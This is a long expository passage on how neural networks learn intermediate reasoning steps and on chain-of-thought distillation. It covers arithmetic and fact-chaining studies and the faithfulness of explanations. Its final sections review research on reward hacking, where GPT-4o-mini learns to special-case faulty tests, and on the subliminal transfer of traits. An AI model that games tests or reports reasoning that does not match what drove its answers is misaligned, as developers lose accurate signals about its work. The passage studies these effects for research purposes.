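Networks can also learn to calculate step by step without seeing the steps written out. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 on modulo 23 arithmetic problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" The network had to answer immediately. When the premises come in the order of the calculation, as they do in this example, they resemble a list of steps with the results left out.

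The network trained on problems with one to five steps, always in order. It solved 100% of new problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

Lin and colleagues used patching to show what the important states contained. In the problem "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", the value of d is 15. Changing the first two premises to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" leaves d at 15, while "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4" makes it 9. They copied hidden states from the changed problems into the original. Around the point where the second step passes its result to the third, the copied states had much less effect when d was still 15 than when it was 9. The states there must therefore hold information about the value of d, not just the numbers that produced it.

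The researchers also limited how far back each position could attend. Accuracy collapsed when a position could attend only to the current premise, but recovered quickly once it could also attend to the result of the previous premise.

They then trained a network on the same problems with the premises shuffled. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%, even when the test premises were in order. It got 92% of the ordered problems right when no premise subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 3% to 5% when two or more did, which is about the rate for guessing among 23 numbers.

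This pattern suggests that the network was chaining the numbers together without working out the variables. In the first example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer of 9, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. But if the second premise is "b = 3 − a", the answer is 4 + (3 − 8) = −1, which is 22 modulo 23. Chaining the numbers with the signs in front of them no longer works, because a is being subtracted.

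The refund shop's student could learn the photo rule because no training case contradicted it. Here the shortcut gave wrong answers to many training problems. Training penalized those errors, but the network still didn't learn the general method.

The network trained on ordered premises had an easier task because the variable it needed was always in the previous premise. Lin and colleagues count this as a shortcut too, but it only helps with finding a value. The patching results suggest that the network still calculated the values one by one.

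Four large models from 2024 showed a similar weakness when they had to answer without written working. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two premises subtracted a variable. The test measured only behavior, so it can't establish that GPT-4o was chaining the numbers.

### Vectors in place of words

Some training methods remove the written steps but still let the model do extra computation before it answers. One of them, CODI, trains the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps. Instead of words, the student produces a fixed number of vectors, called latent thoughts, and learns to match the teacher's hidden state just before the answer.

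Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether these vectors hold the missing steps. They trained a three-layer network with six latent thoughts on the rule

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=(s_{t-1}x_t+1)\bmod 50.$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The answer is 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 modulo 50.

On two-step problems like this one, the network did compute the intermediate result. The researchers could read it with the logit lens at all six latent positions. When they changed the second input, they could restore the right answer every time by copying the original state back in at the marker just before the latent thoughts. Information from the last input went separately, directly to the position where the network gave its answer.

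Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one of the latent positions at a time. Any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy, but neither of the last two was, even though the intermediate result was readable there too.

On three-step problems, the network computed both intermediate results. With four or more steps, the lens and the probes could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results, even at 31 steps. Giving the network up to 20 latent thoughts or up to seven layers did not make more of them readable. When the modulus was a prime number such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

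Liang and Pan's explanation is that some steps erase information. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 can give only 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, whatever the earlier inputs were. In general, multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges values in groups of size $\gcd(x,m)$, the largest number that divides both.

For a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge some values. The chance that none of the last $k$ multipliers merges values is $(20/49)^k$, or about 7% for $k=3$, so the answer often depends mostly on the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones. With a prime modulus, no multiplier merges values, so the network has to keep track of the whole history. The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial task without multiplication, where they could choose how many of the rules merged values.

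The network may still compute the early results in a form that neither the lens nor the probes can detect. But if it relies on multiplication discarding information about those results, its method is a shortcut, and it should do worse on sequences that use only multipliers such as 3, 7 and 9, which keep different values distinct modulo 50.

### Chaining two facts

An intermediate step can also be a fact that the model has to remember. To say when Barack's wife was born, it needs to know that she is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer network on invented facts of this kind, with 20 facts for each of 2,000 entities. The network saw every fact on its own, along with many two-step questions and their answers. They reserved 5% of the facts and used none of them in the two-step questions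 for training.

The network fit its training data after about 14,000 updates, but at that point it answered at most 9% of new two-step questions correctly. After roughly 50 times as many updates, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching and found that the trained network answered in two stages. Its lower layers identified the middle entity, Michelle in the example, and its upper layers looked up the second fact. Early in training, replacing the state that held the middle entity had little effect on the answer, so the network had probably memorized most of the two-step answers.

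The researchers think the network switched from memorizing answers to chaining facts because memorizing takes more storage. In the setting they analyzed, the training data held 40,000 single facts and about 342,000 two-step answers. Memorizing everything would mean storing about 382,000 items, while chaining facts would require at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favors solutions that store less, and a stronger penalty made the switch happen sooner.

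But the network never learned to answer questions that combined two of the reserved facts, even after 2 million updates. It can use a fact as a second step only if its upper layers hold a copy of that fact. If the fact had never served as a second step in training, storing a copy there would not have lowered the training loss. A variant that shared weights between layers did better.

The same kind of network could compare two entities, for example by age, without this problem. It could look up both ages in its lower layers at the same time, so it needed only one copy of each fact and answered correctly even about reserved facts.

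Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, followed up by testing the two steps separately. With enough training, their network learned to use a reserved fact in the first step but never in the second. When they kept certain ordinary facts out of the second step during training, the network could use those facts in the first step but failed on questions that needed them in the second.

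They also found that the middle entity was readable long before the network could use it. While the network was still failing on nearly all new two-step questions, they could identify the middle entity with the logit lens 92% of the time. This happened because training on single facts had already taught the network to produce "Michelle" after "Barack's wife". The network can't look ahead, so its hidden state at that point is the same whether the question ends there or goes on to ask for a birth year.

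Ye and colleagues therefore devised a more demanding form of patching. For example, they take the state after "Barack's wife" and insert it at the same point in a question about the hometown of Ada's boss. If the network answers with Michelle's hometown, the state represents Michelle in a form that the second step can use. This almost never worked early in training, but it did once the network had learned to answer new questions. Over the same period, the states for the same entity became more alike across questions. In larger networks, the states became similar well before accuracy improved, so similarity alone was not enough for accurate answers.

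### What decides whether the steps survive

In these studies, a network computed an intermediate step only when its training answers depended on that step. Wang and colleagues' networks stored a fact for use as a second step only if the training questions used it that way. When the arithmetic was modulo 50, the answers depended little on early inputs, and the early results were no longer readable.

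That condition was not enough, because training also had to find the step. Four-digit multiplication and shuffled premises both penalize shortcuts, yet the small networks failed even on problems like those in training. More such examples might not help them. The networks succeeded when ordered premises, a loss on particular attention heads, or written steps removed in stages tied each intermediate result to a predictable place. For the two-step facts, very long training was enough.

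Two of the studies tested the effect of written steps directly by training without them. The multiplication network failed. In Liang and Pan's experiments, the readable intermediate results disappeared when the researchers removed both the teacher's written steps and the training to match the teacher's hidden state. Written steps can therefore lead a network to compute intermediate results that it would otherwise miss. These results may differ from the ones written in the steps, as the column totals in multiplication did.

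## Does a student trained on a teacher's explanations use them?

A student can gain from a teacher's explanations without using them to reach its answers. In one set of experiments, explanations helped even when researchers scrambled the words and had the student write the explanation after its answer. Students that write long reasoning before they answer seem to depend on it, but training on a teacher's reasoning can improve their answers while making their written steps less accurate.

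### Before the answer, after it or separately

A rationale is an explanation attached to an answer in training data. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual way of training on rationales. The teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, and the developer then fine-tunes the student to produce similar text. The student usually learns from the text alone, because companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities.

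Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the answer. If the rationale comes first, the loss is

$$-\ln p_\theta(r\mid x)-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x,r),$$

and if it comes after the answer, the loss is

$$-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln p_\theta(r\mid x,y).$$

A student that writes its rationale first can read it when it answers. If the student answers first, it has only the question as input, and the developer can stop it before it writes the rationale. Training on rationales can then influence the answer only through the weights, which both terms of the loss adjust.

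In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues (2023) trained a student to produce the answer in response to one marker and the rationale in response to another, so explaining was a side task that the developer could drop after training. They reported that small students trained this way could outperform much larger models with less training data.

Suppose the shop's student learns to write "Approve. The kettle leaks." To predict "leaks", it has to use the customer's description of the fault, which it could ignore if it only had to predict "Approve". Training on the rationale therefore encourages the student to represent the fault, but neither loss requires the decision to depend on it. The student could approve because there is a photo and still correctly report that the kettle leaks.

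### Scrambling the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested how much the position and wording of rationales matter. The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. They used three multiple-choice tests: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities). One QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would likely pitch a baseball faster, and part of the rationale is that bodybuilders are typically stronger.

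These are the percentages correct, averaged over the three students:

| What the student learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
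| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |

Putting the rationale after the answer worked better for every student on every test, though for GPT-2 on OpenBookQA the margin was only about half a point. These students can't have used the written rationale as steps toward the answer, because they wrote it afterward.

Shuffling the words of a rationale hardly changed accuracy when the rationale came after the answer, but accuracy collapsed when the rationale came first. Some of that collapse probably comes from broken output rather than lost reasoning. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 33% suggests that many replies contained no valid answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked most of the words instead of shuffling them, students trained to write the rationale first often filled their replies with mask symbols until they reached the length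 limit.

The researchers found the key tokens by estimating how strongly each part of a rationale affected a trained model's answer, then keeping the 15 highest-scoring tokens out of an average of 36. In the baseball example, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Shuffling the key tokens made almost no difference either. But using 15 words that were only similar in meaning to the answer worked no better than having no rationale, so the useful words had to connect the question to the answer.

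The rationale most likely works as extra labeling. The answer "B" gives the student very little information about what matters in the question, while the word "strength" in the rationale identifies the relevant property. A student that learns to associate strength with throwing speed has learned something useful, even if it never learns the argument that connects them.

This explanation may not extend to problems that need a chain of results. A commonsense question often depends on only one or two facts, and these students already did fairly well when trained on answers alone. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments, the small network trained on answers alone solved almost nothing, and a scrambled list of partial products might not have helped it.

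### Do reasoning models copy the style or the steps?

Newer students often learn from reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and checks. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the form of these traces. They collected about 18,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. They also prompted GPT-4o, which has no such training, to imitate the style by restating the problem, exploring, verifying and combining its findings, using phrases such as "Wait" and "What if" to change direction.

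GPT-4o's imitations of R1's traces worked nearly as well as the originals. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the open model Ministral 8B scored 53% before training, 78% after training on R1's traces and 77% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on questions and answers without traces raised its score only to 56%. When the researchers altered GPT-4o's traces to end in wrong answers, the student still scored 63%.

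Another student, Qwen2.5 32B, did much better than GPT-4o, the teacher it was copying. It solved 5 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, before training and 14 after learning from GPT-4o's traces. GPT-4o solved 5 with the same prompt. The student probably already knew much of the mathematics and learned to spend longer applying it. But "style" here includes checking work and abandoning bad approaches, which are part of solving problems well. Lippmann and Yang don't conclude that style alone is enough, because even the traces with wrong answers contained correct reasoning up to the end.

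Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, separated the content of the steps from their order. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 4,618 correct traces, or on damaged versions of them, and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
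| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5 |

The traces with wrong answers came from a separate set of the same size. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training, while randomizing most of the digits removed less than half of it. The researchers conclude that structure matters far more than the content of each step.

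But the digits mattered enormously once they were all random. Suppose a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces 70% of the originals. The right digit still appears with probability

$$0.3+0.7\times 0.1=0.37,$$

compared with 0.07 for each wrong digit. A student that writes the most probable digit will still be right. If every digit is random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the data train the student to write numbers at random. This simplifies the experiment, because the student also reads damaged digits earlier in the trace. Still, it suggests that the student tolerated the errors because they had no pattern, and consistent errors could be more harmful.

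The damaged traces also count against the idea that phrases such as "Wait" account for the student's performance. A student trained on traces without any sentences containing these phrases still scored 63.0%. When 67% of the reasoning steps were deleted instead, the student used such phrases 45 times as often as the original model but scored only 53.5%.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Scaffolding*, tried to teach the structure of reasoning directly by labeling each step with its role, such as contrast or conclusion, and training students to predict the next role as well as the text. A student with 7 billion weights scored 83% on StrategyQA, which requires working out unstated steps, compared with 75% after ordinary training on rationales. This higher accuracy doesn't establish the researchers' description of their students as "genuine reasoners, not just fluent mimics". The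 students also still used predicted roles when answering, so this part of the support was not removed.

### Reasoning in an unfamiliar voice

Correct reasoning is not always the best training material. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written solutions with traces from a larger language model. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% after training on the human solutions and 23% after training on the traces. Even traces that ended in wrong answers could be better training data than the human solutions.

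Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons: traces with wrong answers often contain many valid steps, and their wording is closer to what the student would write itself. To test the second idea, they had a model paraphrase the human solutions, and students learned more from the paraphrases. Correctness still mattered on the Countdown number puzzles, where three students scored 16% to 21% after training on traces with wrong answers and 34% to 38% after training on those with right answers.

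An unfamiliar style can also damage an ability the student already has. In 2026, researchers trained several open models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, which requires long written reasoning. This happened even when the teacher was the stronger model, so a weak teacher can't be the full explanation.

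The damage seems to be shallow, since a small amount of training on the student's own earlier replies, on topics unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of its performance. Starting the student's answer with text from the original model also helped. In models that can reason before replying, training only on the replies did less harm than training that changed how the model reasoned. These results suggest that the students could still solve the problems but had adopted a way of writing that they couldn't reason well in. This explanation is tentative, and reinforcement learning didn't consistently restore performance.

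### Tracing sentences to the teacher

If a student has learned more than the training text, its teacher's habits should also appear on new questions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, checked this by having a trained student answer new questions. They then measured how probable each sentence was under three models: the teacher, the student before training and the student after it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$, they used the geometric mean,

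$$p=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln q_k\Big),$$

which keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they have more tokens.

Suppose the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.66, the original student gives it 0.20 and the trained student gives it 0.70. The researchers call this a teacher sentence because the teacher's probability is much higher than the original student's. If the original student's probability is much higher than the teacher's, it is a student sentence. If all three probabilities are nearly equal, it is a shared sentence. The remaining sentences are boosted: the teacher and original student gave them similar probabilities, but training changed the student's probability, usually upward.

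In three distilled models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common early in the output, during question analysis and planning. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences in wrong ones, so training also strengthened some unhelpful patterns.

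The students had clearly carried their teachers' ways of writing over to new questions. This doesn't show that the teacher-like sentences produced the right answers, because an easy question might make both more likely. A training experiment by Liu, Yan and colleagues gives better evidence. Training on the traces with the most teacher sentences raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over training on traces chosen at random. But choosing traces by the number of teacher sentences also favors longer traces, which may account for some of the gain.

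*Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) compared how often DeepSeek-R1 and its students move from one kind of step to another, such as from calculating to concluding. The students could reproduce a similar pattern, but they diverged from R1 on simpler problems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that after distillation, a student's attention fell more often on the same sentences of a trace as its teacher's, though the student may not use them in the same way.

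### Learning from problems the teacher can't solve

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that in on-policy distillation, where a student trains on its own writing, the student can learn just as much from problems its teacher fails as from problems its teacher solves.

The researchers had each teacher try every training problem four times, then made three sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher solved every time, those it never solved, and a random selection. Students reached nearly the same accuracy whichever set they trained on. Training on grade-school problems, or on especially hard ones, still gave more than 80% of the usual gain. They conclude that students learn the teacher's reasoning behavior, not its answers to particular problems.

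The conclusion about answers is well supported, because a teacher that never reaches the right answer can't pass it on. "Reasoning behavior" is less specific, since it could mean sound methods but also a habit of checking work or writing at greater length.

Students also improved on kinds of problems that weren't in their training, which memorizing answers is unlikely to explain. After training only on short mathematics problems in English, they did better on mathematics problems in Chinese and on long problems made by joining several together. Some improved at programming without training on any programming problems.

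A student developed from the same base model as its teacher came close to the teacher's level even in subjects outside its training, while a student with a different base model improved mainly on the kind of problem it trained on. One student learned much more from Polaris-7B, which shared its base model, than from Light-R1-14B, which was better at math but had a different base model.

To look for the cause, Li, Kong and colleagues compared the 16 tokens to which the student and the teacher each gave the highest probability of coming next. The two lists overlapped more and more during training when the models shared a base, but the overlap stayed flat or fell when their bases differed. A teacher made by further training the student's own base model may differ from the student in a fairly small and consistent way, which the student can learn from almost any problem.

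Students also picked up their teachers' weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B, a teacher specialized in mathematics, was worse at science than its student. Training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the training problems were about mathematics or science. The student seems to have moved toward the teacher's behavior as a whole, since learning only good reasons for mathematical steps would be unlikely to make it worse at science.

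### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

None of this shows whether a student's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. Researchers test this faithfulness more directly by changing the reasoning. Suppose the shop's student writes, "The kettle leaks, so it is faulty. Approve." Researchers can make the student decide before it writes any reasoning. They can change "leaks" to "works perfectly" and see whether the decision changes. Or they can replace the reasoning with uninformative text, such as "Yeah, that seems correct. I think I got it", an example from *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025).

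Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic developed several tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that models' answers depended heavily on the written steps for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

The planted-answer test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 instead checks whether a model's explanation mentions a hint the model used. In an earlier test of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern.

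If the shop's student still approves after the edit, it may be ignoring its reasoning, or it may have used the customer's message to correct the mistake. If it now refuses, its decision depends on the text it was given, though it might rely less on text it wrote itself.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether a student can use a teacher's steps. It gives the student part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. A correct solution may be poor training material if the student can't continue from its intermediate steps.

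### Better answers and worse explanations

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, examined a distilled student's answers and reasoning separately. They trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's written solutions to questions from US medical licensing exams. The student's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, scored on its most common answer across 64 attempts at each question.

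They then had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check single steps of the reasoning for factual errors. Leaving out steps it was unsure about, it judged 30.6% of the student's steps wrong before training and 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. The figures depend on the judge, but every judge the researchers used found an increase of between 8 and 20 percentage points. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them also found more errors after training (40.7%) than before (27.4%).

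Much of the gain in accuracy came from questions that the student had been close to getting right. For 123 of the 159 questions it newly got right, the right option had already been its second most common answer. To write like the teacher, the student needed many more medical facts, and a correct final answer was little evidence that those facts were right. Even when the student chose the right option both before and after training, the error rate in its reasoning rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who kept only traces with right answers would therefore keep many false steps, and the traces that pass this filter can also transmit a teacher's dispositions.

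After training, the student seems to have relied more on its reasoning, even though that reasoning contained more false statements. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it had settled on its answer first and justified it afterward, in which case the errors might have been harmless. They stopped the reasoning at successive points and measured the probability of each option. Before any reasoning, the answer's probability averaged 0.75 in the original student and 0.64 in the trained one, which also settled on its answer later. The trained student could still reach the right option if a false statement concerned an option it was going to reject anyway, or if later steps made up for the mistake.

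The pattern didn't hold on ARC-Challenge, a science test with short rationales closely tied to the answers, where the error rate fell slightly. It also didn't hold for Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker at medicine and improved in both its answers and its steps. The risk seems greatest when a student can write like an expert but lacks the knowledge to get the details right, and the answer is too simple to reveal the errors.

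### When an explanation is evidence of the reason

A fluent explanation is weak evidence about how a student reached its answer if the student was trained to write such explanations. Suppose a student that uses the stated reason writes a convincing explanation 95% of the time, and one that only imitates explanations does so 90% of the time. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a convincing explanation raises the probability that the student uses the reason only to

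$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 51\%.$$

A test is more informative if students that use their reasons would pass it at a very different rate from students that only imitate explanations. Suppose 80% of students that use their reasons would change their decision after a relevant edit, but only 20% of imitators would. A changed decision then raises the probability that a student uses its reasons from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better-written explanation may add almost no evidence while a simple edit can add a lot.

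A student that writes its explanation after its answer can't have used that explanation to reach the answer, although both may come from the same information inside the network. If the student writes the explanation first, it may use it as a working step. The evidence for this is strongest when the student can't answer without the explanation and changing the explanation's content changes the answer to match.

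Passing such a test shows that the student uses an intermediate step, but not that it has learned a principle. The shop's student might refuse a refund whenever its reasoning contains "The kettle works perfectly". It would then be using its written reasoning as it appears to, but it would also wrongly refuse a customer who ordered a kettle and received a working toaster.

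## Can reasons be passed on when every output is acceptable?

A student model can pick up a bad tendency from training data in which every final answer is good. In one small experiment, a model trained only on honest code cheated more afterward, probably because the reasoning before the code was often about passing tests. Researchers have since found that they can reduce bad behavior by changing the prompt in a training example and leaving the output alone.

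### Honest code from a prompt that invited cheating

Reward hacking means satisfying the test or score for a task without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model asked to write a function that adds two numbers might write one that always returns 7, because the only test is 3 + 4. People usually assume a model does this because its training rewarded similar tricks that the scoring failed to catch. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* whether a model could learn to cheat even if the scoring caught every trick.

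They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with a few tests each, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to add special code for the wrong one. They instructed it in the system prompt to do this if necessary and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only the honest ones, which left 146 examples of written reasoning followed by code. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the original prompt and another without it. Training the second copy was a form of context distillation, except that the researchers had discarded every response in which the prompt had led the model to be dishonest.

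On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the prompt cheated less than the original model, and the copy trained without it cheated more. The text of the post gives no percentages for these changes, but it reports that the second copy cheated nearly as much as a model trained entirely on cheating solutions with the prompt in place. A commenter pointed out that this comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model trained on cheating only when the prompt asks for it may just learn to follow instructions.

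### Thinking about the tests

Azarbal and colleagues think the written reasoning caused the difference. A language model they used to check the traces found that 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model spotted the mistake, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function.

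When the prompt is there, such reasoning is a natural response to it. When the prompt is gone, the student learns to bring up the tests without being asked. But every example also ends in honest code, so it isn't obvious why the student should cheat more overall. Let $m$ stand for reasoning that dwells on passing the tests. Then

$$P(\text{cheat})=P(m)\,P(\text{cheat}\mid m)+P(\text{not } m)\,P(\text{cheat}\mid \text{not } m).$$

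Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reasons this way 5% of the time, and that it cheats in 50% of those cases and 2% of the rest, or 4.4% overall. Training on honest code lowers the two cheating rates to 30% and 1%, but training on the traces makes the model reason this way 32% of the time. It now cheats 10.3% of the time, more than twice as often as before. If the model had instead reasoned this way 60% of the time before training and 32% after, its overall cheating rate would have fallen from 30.8% to 10.3%.

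The results for other models are consistent with this. The researchers trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on the examples that GPT-4o-mini had written. Training without the prompt made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made the two GPT-4.1 models, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. In every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

The increases in cheating by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are better evidence than this last comparison. Training on an honest solution strongly discourages cheating when the prompt invites it, and the copies trained with the prompt got 146 such solutions. They might have ended up cheating less than the others even if no trace had mentioned a test. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cheated more after training than before.

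Azarbal and colleagues conclude that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. In these examples, though, the suspicious reasoning often didn't lead to the output. Reasoning in favor of passing a faulty test can't explain why the model wrote a correct function. The student seems to have learned to bring up a consideration that the teacher brought up but didn't act on.

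### How good is the evidence?

Some cheating could have passed the filter, since a language model did the grading. But with so few examples, the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three special-cased solutions that the grader had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, in which the model reasoned and then picked either an honest program or a special-cased one. That version needed no grader, so imperfect filtering is unlikely to fully explain the effect.

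Filtering may also favor problems on which cheating is awkward, where the model may talk about cheating without doing it. If the filter drops the problems where the model did cheat, the rest will contain more of this talk. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this concern, because a problem on which the model cheats 80% of the time still produces at least one honest response about 89% of the time.

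The most important missing experiment is to train on the code alone, with the reasoning deleted. If the extra cheating disappeared, it must have come from the reasoning. Several readers asked for this experiment, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. They also predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

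The experiment covered only one coding task and its multiple-choice variant. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Even if the reasoning did cause the effect, it's not clear what training strengthened. *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a comment on the experiment, distinguishes two claims: that what a model writes before answering affects how it behaves in new situations, and that the computation that produced the writing does too. The experiment tests only the first. Training makes the text more probable through whatever change to the weights is easiest, and that change may not involve the computation that originally produced the text.

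The student's reason for writing about the tests can't be quite the same as the teacher's, because the teacher was prompted to pass them and the student wasn't. The student may have come to treat passing tests as a goal, or it may have learned to write remarks about tests before code and then followed its own remarks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The student might also have learned to cheat from something no reader could find in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers give a teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt to love cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student on the numbers, then ask it about animals, and it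 may now favor cats. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this can happen even after filtering has removed every meaningful trace of the trait.

The standard explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes with each weight on some input, such as a list of numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

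$$\delta\approx\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's training step can't point away from the teacher's change in weights, whatever the input was about. If imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student toward the teacher's weights, it may also move the student toward the teacher's animal preferences.

This is a serious alternative to the explanation based on reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student. The teacher had a prompt instead of changed weights, so the calculation doesn't apply directly, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with prompted teachers. Even the innocent-looking traces could have passed on a tendency to cheat.

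Azarbal and colleagues used the other models to test for this. They reasoned that a purely subliminal effect would not transfer to a different model, and some of the effect did. They allow that subliminal learning may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since weakened that test by showing that subliminal learning can occur between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, although the effect is much weaker than when the models are the same. The researchers trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a favorite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When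 the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, those figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. GPT-4o could therefore have picked up a little cheating this way, especially since all four models came from OpenAI and may be more closely related than outsiders can tell. But many of the traces discussed the tests openly, so the reasoning is the more likely explanation for GPT-4o.

Subliminal learning doesn't seem to pass reasons from one model to another. Tang and colleagues generated number sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number, with no relation between one number and the next. In Pythia models, these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed push to its internal activity in one direction. On that account, the student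 inherits a preference, for example for cats, without any reason for it.

Papers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. The steering-vector paper reports it only with compact weight changes such as LoRA adapters, and a 2026 paper is titled *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights.

### Supplying a reason for bad behavior

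If deleting a prompt can teach a model the behavior that the prompt explained, adding one might prevent the model from learning it. Two teams reported in October 2025 that this works and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

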